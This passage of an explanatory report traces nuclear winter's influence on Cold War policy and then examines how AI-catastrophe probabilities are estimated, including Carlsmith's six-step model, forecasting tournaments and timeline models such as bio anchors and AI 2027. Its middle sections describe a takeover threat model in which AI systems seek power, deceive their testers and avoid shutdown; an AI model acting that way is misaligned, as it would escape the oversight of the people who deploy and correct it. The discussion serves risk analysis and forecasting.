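American officials paid attention. Congress had held a hearing on the effects of nuclear war in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks published, and scientists on both sides testified several times in 1984 and 1985. Congress ordered the Defense Department to review the science and its implications for policy, then asked it to redo the report. Congress also required talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies. According to Scouras and colleagues, more than 25 researchers in four countries completed eleven comprehensive studies in eight years. Some of the studies had funding from the Defense Department and other American agencies.

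The Defense Department's 1985 report accepted that the climate might be at risk but concluded that existing policy was right. It argued that the danger made preventing nuclear war even more important, and that this meant maintaining deterrence. It rejected the hope that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders, because nobody could know what they believed. It also criticized Soviet scientists for mostly repeating American analysis so far, and their government for using it as propaganda.

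Others also used nuclear winter to support what they already wanted. The Soviet government cited it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. President Reagan used it to justify his planned missile defense, though Sagan had calculated that the catastrophe might still happen even if only 5 to 30 percent of the warheads got through.

There is some evidence that American and Soviet leaders took the idea seriously. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might have no victor because it would wipe out the earth as we know it. Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that Russian and American scientists' work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Ross says Gorbachev took the prospect far more seriously than the Reagan administration did.

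The evidence for an effect on decisions is weaker. The political scientist Leon Goure testified in 1984 that there was no public sign that nuclear winter had changed Soviet strategy or civil defense. Gorbachev came to power the following year, so that testimony can't settle what influenced him. But his own account came more than a decade after the events, and he had a reputation as a peacemaker to protect. He and Reagan also had other reasons to reduce their arsenals, including the cost of the arms race and the hundreds of millions of deaths that everyone already expected from a war. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the cuts. The 1983 work clearly changed what governments studied and discussed, but it is unknown whether it led to any reduction in warheads.

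### Who had reasons to exaggerate, and who to play it down

Critics said advocates had oversold a preliminary model. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) pointed out that the publicity came before the scientific paper. Sagan's colleagues presented the findings to almost 100 scientists in April 1983, and the public heard about them in *Parade* and at a Washington conference around the end of October. Readers could not check the assumptions until *Science* published the paper on 23 December, nearly two months later.

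The order of publication doesn't make the science wrong, and Sagan discussed the uncertainties at length in his *Foreign Affairs* article. But he also told policymakers there that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions", when hardly anyone outside the group had had time to disagree. Scouras and colleagues add that scientists often ended their papers with calls for disarmament, in the 1980s and again after 2007, which made it easier for opponents to dismiss the physics as politics. The novelist Michael Crichton was still using the episode as an example of politicized science twenty years later.

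Ross, a historian, focuses instead on the interests of the theory's opponents. He says the strongest opposition came from scientists tied to the military, especially at the Livermore laboratory, which stood to gain from Reagan's weapons program. Edward Teller, the laboratory's most famous physicist, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not directly deny that smoke might cool the climate, but argued that too much was uncertain. Ross thinks the same interests still play a role today, because a first strike is a less credible threat if it would starve the country that launches it. He also complains that the weapons laboratories, which have much more money than university researchers, don't work with those researchers on shared assumptions.

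Both accounts describe real incentives, but neither predicts the results very well. Livermore's own model produced drops of 30 to 35 °C under the smoke in the 1980s, and in 2020 its researchers found a larger effect than Los Alamos had. Schneider and Thompson, who did most to moderate the original claims, were not weapons scientists. Whether to expect 5 million tons of soot or almost none depends on how much fuel a city holds and how its fires burn, and a reader can't learn that from who paid for the work.

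Those questions went unanswered partly because governments stopped asking them. The end of the Cold War made a huge nuclear exchange seem unlikely, and Scouras and colleagues consider this the main reason interest faded. They also blame the mixing of science with politics and the lack of practical policies between doing nothing and near-total disarmament. But by their count, major studies had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, before the Cold War ended. After 2007, some of the research funding came from private foundations and groups opposed to nuclear weapons, which did not ease suspicions about the work.

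Toon, one of the five scientists who made the 1983 estimates, was due to lecture at Stanford University in October 2026 on what is still unknown about nuclear winter. CISAC's announcement of the lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), states that no federal agency has set up a research program since the National Academies recommended one. It also lists measurements that would help, such as satellite surveys of buildings to show how much fuel cities contain. There are still no measurements of smoke from burning buildings, which was the source of more than half the soot in the 1983 calculation.

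## How are probabilities of an AI catastrophe put together, and why do they differ so much?

Estimates of the risk from AI depend mostly on things that nobody can test in advance, such as whether people would notice in time that they were losing control of a machine. By contrast, scientists could in principle measure how much smoke a burning city makes by burning some buildings.

The earliest figures were opinions about the combined risk from all dangers, not just AI. In his 1996 book, Leslie estimated about a 30 percent chance that humanity would die out within five centuries. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and called this a subjective opinion. Neither showed a calculation that a reader could repeat.

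The organizers of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford polled the participants. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100, and a 19 percent chance of extinction from any cause. The organizers told readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. His AI estimate is a product model with two factors. He started from a roughly even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly every task within the century, so his one-in-ten estimate implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it does. He warned that any of his figures could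 easily be three times too high or too low.

### Six steps to 5 percent

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the question into smaller steps. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He considered one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which people build AI systems whose goals differ from what they intended, the systems gain power because power helps with almost any goal, and humanity permanently loses control. He gave each step a conditional probability. Two years later, the company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same steps.

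| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
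| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

For the first step, Carlsmith relied on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' research and expert opinion, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He gave the second step a 20 percent chance of being false because businesses might manage with specialized tools that don't plan.

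He found the third step hardest to judge. Developers train AI systems by selecting for good behavior, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that produce it, so he expected it to be very hard to make a completely safe system. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets, and ordinary testing might expose most of the dangerous ones.

Carlsmith's first four steps multiply to a 13.5 percent chance of a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thought that smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings, but that careless developers might press ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest. The fifth step goes from damage on that scale to the end of human control, and he thought the world might well mount an effective response before then. He said he had not thought much about the sixth.

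Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that skip one of the steps. When he entered low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He published the numbers mainly so that others could say where they disagreed.

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, without publishing new values for the steps. Small changes would have been enough, since multiplying each of the first five values by 1.15, which moves 40 percent to 46 and 65 percent to 75, doubles the total. Someone who now treats the first two steps as settled and keeps the 2021 values for the other four gets 9.9 percent.

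### The same steps, with answers four million times apart

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers to estimate the probability of each step, and twelve let it publish their numbers. The highest overall probability was above 77 percent, almost four million times the lowest, which was 0.00002 percent. The median was a little under 3 percent, but three very high answers raised the mean to about 17 percent.

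Most of that gap comes from two of the six steps. The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest total, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave one of the highest, nearly agreed on whether the technology would arrive by 2070 (75 and 77 percent), so better forecasts of when it will arrive would not bring their totals closer. On the third step, the difficulty of making AI safe, Thorstad put 0.1 percent and Kokotajlo 75. On the fifth, whether the trouble would grow into a permanent loss of human power, Thorstad put 0.5 percent and Kokotajlo 95. These two differences multiply to a factor of more than 140,000, while the other four steps together contribute a factor of 14.

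Reviewers could also reach the same total for opposite reasons, so a survey that collected only totals would have missed their disagreement. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at about 2 percent. Wallace gave the technology a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2070 but thought a trillion-dollar failure 95 percent likely if the earlier steps happened. The engineer put those two probabilities at 90 percent and 10 percent.

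The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps and much lower ones to the last three. Part of the difference is about ethics rather than prediction. They put the last step, that a world permanently run by machines would be a disaster, at 40 percent. Carlsmith put it at 95 percent and saw no strong reason to defer to forecasters on an ethical question.

The superforecasters put the total at 1 percent when asked for it directly, five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' individual products. The choice of date also mattered. Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070, they gave a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200.

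### Do more steps mean a lower answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the risk from AI, distrusts this way of estimating. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy," in which a person can make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into many steps, giving each a reasonable-sounding probability, and multiplying them.

Estimates built from many steps tend to put the probability of catastrophe too low, for two reasons. People hesitate to put any step at 99 percent, so each nearly certain step they add lowers the total more than it should. Ten steps at 99.5 percent each give a total of 95 percent, but ten at 95 percent give only 60. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite the efforts of governments and companies to prevent it,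 those institutions are less competent than we hoped and more likely to fail at the next step too.

Nate Soares, the reviewer who gave the highest total, applied this criticism to Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he praised the report's reasoning and agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent, but thought that number "much too low". He also thought Carlsmith should have split survival into steps instead of catastrophe, because survival is what needs many things to go right. This choice can change the estimate substantially. If avoiding catastrophe takes six independent successes, each with a 90 percent chance, the risk is 47 percent, even though failure at any one step is unlikely.

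Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. He rewrote his six-step argument with three steps (65, 35 and 20 percent) and again got about 5 percent. He also restated it in terms of avoiding catastrophe. He recognized that these are weak tests, because he already knew the answer the six steps gave.

His reply to the general objection was better. An estimator who doesn't write out the steps can easily forget how many there are. A specific story can even seem more likely than the general event that includes it. The research group AI Impacts found an example in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median was 5 percent. It asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control the AI. The median was 10 percent, even though the second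 outcome is only one part of the first and so can't be more probable.

Both errors are real, so their sizes matter. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay by a health economist who posts as Froolow, compares two kinds of estimate from 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. Froolow asked them for a direct estimate of the chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if someone invents human-level AI, and for a probability for each of six steps resembling Carlsmith's.

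| Group | Direct estimate | Product of the average answers for each step |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

Splitting the question into steps lowered the answer by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. Kokotajlo gave 65 percent overall, but his six answers multiply to 44 percent, a third lower. Even the fivefold gap among superforecasters is tiny next to the factor of four million between the highest and lowest estimates, so Yudkowsky's fallacy can account for only a small part of the disagreement. These comparisons don't show whether the direct answers or the products are closer to the truth.

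### When the guesses move together

Correlation between the steps can have a much larger effect. Suppose the probability of each of six steps is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal odds, so each averages 0.5. If the six probabilities are independent, their product averages 0.5 multiplied by itself six times, or 1.6 percent. If they always move together, all six are 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The product is then either one in a million or 53.1 percent, and it averages 26.6 percent, which is 17 times as high as in the independent case even though each step still averages 0.5.

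At least some of the steps leading to an AI catastrophe are correlated. If AI turns out to be good at deceiving its testers, for instance, they are more likely to deploy a dangerous system and less likely to catch it afterwards. An analyst who treats those two steps as independent will underestimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Opinions are also correlated, since someone pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others. Froolow's essay shows the effect of removing that correlation.

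### Can uncertainty dissolve the risk?

Froolow borrowed the method that Sandberg and colleagues had used to recombine published guesses for the Drake equation, and ran it 5,000 times on the survey answers. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3 percent. Froolow's headline estimate was 1.6 percent, and Froolow concluded that people who worry about AI had overestimated the danger because they ignored the uncertainty in their inputs.

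The estimate attracted attention partly because Froolow had entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. The fund put the risk at around 15 percent and had said that an answer of 3 percent would greatly change its plans.

The effect that Froolow describes is easy to see in the example with six independent factors of 0.1 or 0.9.

| Factors that come out at 0.9 | Chance of this | Product |
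|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.6% | 53% |
| Five | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| Four | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| Three or fewer | 65.6% | 0.07% or less |

The median product is 0.07 percent, but the mean is 1.6 percent, and more than half of that mean comes from the one case in 64 where every factor is high. Because no probability exceeds 1, high factors can't make up for even one low factor, so most draws are far below the mean.

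It doesn't follow that the risk is lower than the mean. Ranges mattered so much for the Drake equation because each draw was a number of civilizations, and the chance of an empty galaxy depends mostly on the lowest numbers. In the AI calculation each draw is already the probability of the event in question. To get the overall chance of the event, one takes the plain average of the draws. For independent factors, that average equals the product of the factors' own averages:

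average of (p1 × p2 × … × p6) = (average of p1) × (average of p2) × … × (average of p6)

Widening the range around each input doesn't change this, as long as the average of each input stays the same. The plain average of Froolow's 5,000 draws was 9.65 percent, six times the headline estimate.

The 1.6 percent came from a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, which very low values pull down strongly. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of probabilities, and converts the result back to a probability. A reader of the essay pointed out that the total chance of catastrophe can't be 1.6 percent, because the risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the draws, and those draws alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent.

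Using the geometric mean of the odds can lead someone to turn down a good bet. Suppose an event has either a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of happening, and you think the two are equally likely. Your overall chance of seeing the event is then 25 percent. A bet that pays you $80 if it happens and loses you $20 if it doesn't would gain you $5 on average. But the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9 percent, and at that probability you would expect to lose money and decline the bet.

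Geometric means are appropriate for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and in some large tests they have been more accurate than plain averages. Froolow's draws are different because each one combines answers from up to six people, and possibly none of them believes the result. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising from 1.6 to about 7 percent when Froolow left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

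Combining answers from different respondents also removed the correlation between each person's answers. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean of the results was about 17 percent, compared with 9.65 percent when the answers were shuffled. Some respondents skipped questions, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same answers, but much of the drop probably comes from mixing pessimists' high estimates with other people's lower ones.

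A median works for reporting what a typical respondent thinks, since a few absurd answers barely move it. But it is a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe when most of the risk lies in a minority of cases. Froolow replied to critics that the choice of average was a side issue, and that funders should look at the whole distribution because a low-risk world and a high-risk one call for different plans. That argument holds up. The uncertainty is a good reason to find out which kind of world we live in, but it doesn't lower the risk in the meantime.

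### 169 forecasters and four months of argument

Most of these estimates came from people who answered alone, and often quickly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tested whether people would agree after a long discussion. According to the working paper *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), it had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

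The participants made forecasts on dozens of risks and shorter-range questions. Over four stages, they wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their numbers. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say, because nobody can score the extinction forecasts.

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
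|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' figure for extinction by AI is about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The ratio is almost the same for extinction by nuclear war, to which the median nuclear expert gave 0.55 percent and the median superforecaster 0.074 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Some of the gap over AI therefore seems to reflect a general attitude to catastrophe rather than knowledge of any one technology.

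The forecasts behind the medians also varied widely. One participant later reported giving extinction from AI a 22 percent probability, and another recalled a teammate who thought only God could end the world. Some answers were careless, such as those that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

Who took part probably mattered too. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider AI one of the world's most serious problems. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. In a later survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost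 any goal, which Carlsmith's third and fourth steps depend on. Surveys of AI experts in general can therefore give very different results from surveys of people who study AI risk.

The participants' numbers weren't independent of earlier ones either. The background material on AI risk listed seven previous estimates, and four of them were exactly 5 percent. A participant unsure whether to write 0.5 or 5 percent would very likely have noticed this. The wording of a question can have an even larger effect on people with no settled view. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. The institute hasn't shown how much this affects experts, though one of its employees expected a smaller effect on people who had already thought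 about the subject.

Four months of argument and the prospect of payment changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence impartially, since each side learned what the other knew. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more readily on questions where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried the others were.

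That explanation is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if the worried participants were right that AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability. Participants also gave more ordinary reasons for the lack of movement. They had 59 questions to cover, they argued in written comments instead of conversation, and they had sometimes forgotten what they were discussing by the time a reply came.

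The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range political and economic questions, so their record gives only limited support to their lower number, 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that they underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. This is a reason to trust their estimate less, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3 percent is correct.

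### Why eight more weeks barely helped

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more intensive version, described in its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

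The skeptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. The debate had little to do with these small changes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

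Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work.

The organizers asked the participants to look for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by only about 5 percent.

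An example from the project shows why even an informative question does so little to narrow the disagreement. A skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent might think a certain warning sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.4 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent. Even after more than tripling, the estimate would still be far below 20 percent. The two groups were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how well AI safety research was going, while the skeptics wanted to see AI systems actually seeking power or helping to create lethal technologies.

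The two groups started from different assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable machine. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected something similar once humans were no longer the most intelligent beings. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. The two groups could therefore read the same six-step model and differ greatly in how much they trusted it.

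The disagreement shrank when the organizers extended the period to a thousand years and counted other disasters, such as the loss of half the human population or a severe, widespread fall in well-being. The skeptics' median estimate was then 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Much of the original gap, which was more than a hundredfold, came from disagreement about timing and which outcomes to count rather than about whether AI is dangerous.

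## How accurate have simple forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can score a forecast that AI will destroy humanity, but most such forecasts start from an estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability. Carlsmith, for example, started by estimating a 65 percent chance that highly capable AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. People can check these estimates as the dates pass, and the inputs even sooner.

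### A date calculated from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method, biological anchors, has four steps:

1. Guess how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23. Cotra took her guesses, or anchors, from biology. Several started from the computing power of a human brain and varied the length of the tasks that the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation in animal brains over the whole of evolution.
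2. Lower that number each year, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations.
3. Estimate how fast the price of an operation will fall and how much developers will spend on one training run. Spending divided by price gives the number of operations they can afford.
4. Find the year in which the affordable number reaches the required one.

Cotra then averaged over the anchors, giving them a combined 90 percent of the weight and reserving 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low (Epoch AI, *Grokking bioanchors*). The 2020 model gave roughly a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050 (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*).

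Her report was 169 pages long, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, considered the method's complexity a drawback. He still thought it was the best available way to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, as he wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes.

Nobody can yet say whether the forecast of 2050 was right, but five years of data were enough to check its inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox checked them in 2025, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on prices and spending. Her main error was in the second step, where she assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year. The actual gain was about 200 percent a year.

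Cotra based her 30 percent mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68 percent a year. She lowered the figure because she expected slower progress on a transformative system than on a narrow test with a clear score. Later research found that algorithms improve fastest on the hardest tasks, where there is most left to gain. She had warned readers about this input, writing, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

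Together, these errors led the model to forecast that effective computing power (the operations developers can afford, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the model required total growth of about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate, that would take about 22 years at the forecast pace and 12 years at the actual one.

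| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Correct computing power, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's computing power, correct algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both correct | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Starting from 2020, the first row ends in 2042 and the last in 2032. Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave a later date, but it was just as sensitive to growth. When Crox put the new figures into researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

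By 2022 Cotra had revised her forecast, giving transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of these changes was a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore moved the date ten years earlier, which looks like the right direction, without directly correcting the input that was most wrong. The revision reflects well on her judgment, but it also shows how many other settings in the model she could have changed.

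Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. In a dialogue quoted in *Bio Anchors*, he predicted that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another biological estimate that put human-level AI 30 years away, and that it would be "exactly as informative then as it is now". He also expected researchers to find a new approach long before 2050, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

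Yudkowsky was largely right that the choice of anchors mattered little. Astral Codex Ten found that removing all of them except the most plausible, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. Because growth is 10.7-fold a year, an anchor that is too high by a factor of a thousand delays the date by only about three years. But the growth rates did matter, and someone who had measured them correctly in 2020 would have made a forecast that seemed startlingly early then but looks ordinary now. The new approach that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by early 2026, though he was right that 2050 was probably too late.

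The model was also too confident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now think most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, attributed this to using single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. Single values in the Drake equation had likewise hidden the chance of an empty galaxy.

### A gold medal at 2.3 percent

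The 2022 tournament that asked superforecasters and experts about extinction had 172 questions, many about the near future. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
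| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred on all four tests, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The four results are closely related, since they all followed from language models improving faster than people expected, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise. If the tests were unrelated, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 by the experts', which would be strong evidence against the superforecasters.

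Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

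Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

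The institute also found that forecasters' short-range accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of the long-term risks, so nobody can use these results to decide which group's estimate for extinction by AI to trust. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and the experts 9 percent, that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

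### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. They pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

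One of the timing models behind *AI 2027* extended METR's measured trend in AI time horizons. METR gives AI systems tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, such as 50%. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, one can easily calculate when it will reach a working month. The model also gave weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

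titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that the assumed shape of this curve did most of the work, and that the data mattered much less than readers would think. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time. The doublings then take 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months, and however many there are, the total never exceeds 60 months. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite within five years, whether AI starts from tasks of an hour or a second.

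| Time horizon at the start | Months to reach a working month, steady doubling | Months to reach a working month, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 | 32 |
| 1 minute | 80 | 45 |
| 1 second | 115 | 52 |

With steady doubling, starting from a second instead of an hour adds almost six years to the forecast. On the faster curve, the same 3,600-fold reduction in starting ability adds only 20 months. When a model is this insensitive to the present state of AI, its answer depends mostly on the choice of curve.

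The measurements are a smaller problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that equals only about seven months of progress if the horizon doubles every six months.

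Some evidence supports a faster curve. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Doublings that keep getting shorter would produce those numbers, but so would a single speedup. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a single speedup in several measures of ability, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Greenblatt also noted that progress in 2025 was slower than some arguments for very rapid growth implied. Those arguments might have put the time horizon at eight hours by August.

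In August 2026, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project accepted part of the criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that using time horizons to predict when coding will be automated has "huge weaknesses". They said it is unclear how long a horizon automation would require, and that disagreement over the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different predictions. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

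### Too fast, then too slow

The year 2027 was never the central forecast of the *AI 2027* scenario's authors, as titotal acknowledges. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027*, contributors to the scenario's forecasts predicted the same events much later, partly because real experiments can take months or years. The scenario should be scored by its detailed predictions, as its own authors did in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

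That average covers very different results. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, AI had sped up research only 17 percent as much as they had predicted, while benchmark scores and data centers did better. The leading AI companies' revenue was 80 percent of the prediction and later exceeded it.

Kokotajlo's own dates got earlier throughout 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
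|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | A company would give up its software engineers sooner than its AI | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would give up its human AI researchers sooner than its AI | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the April change, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the last one. All of the November authors expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

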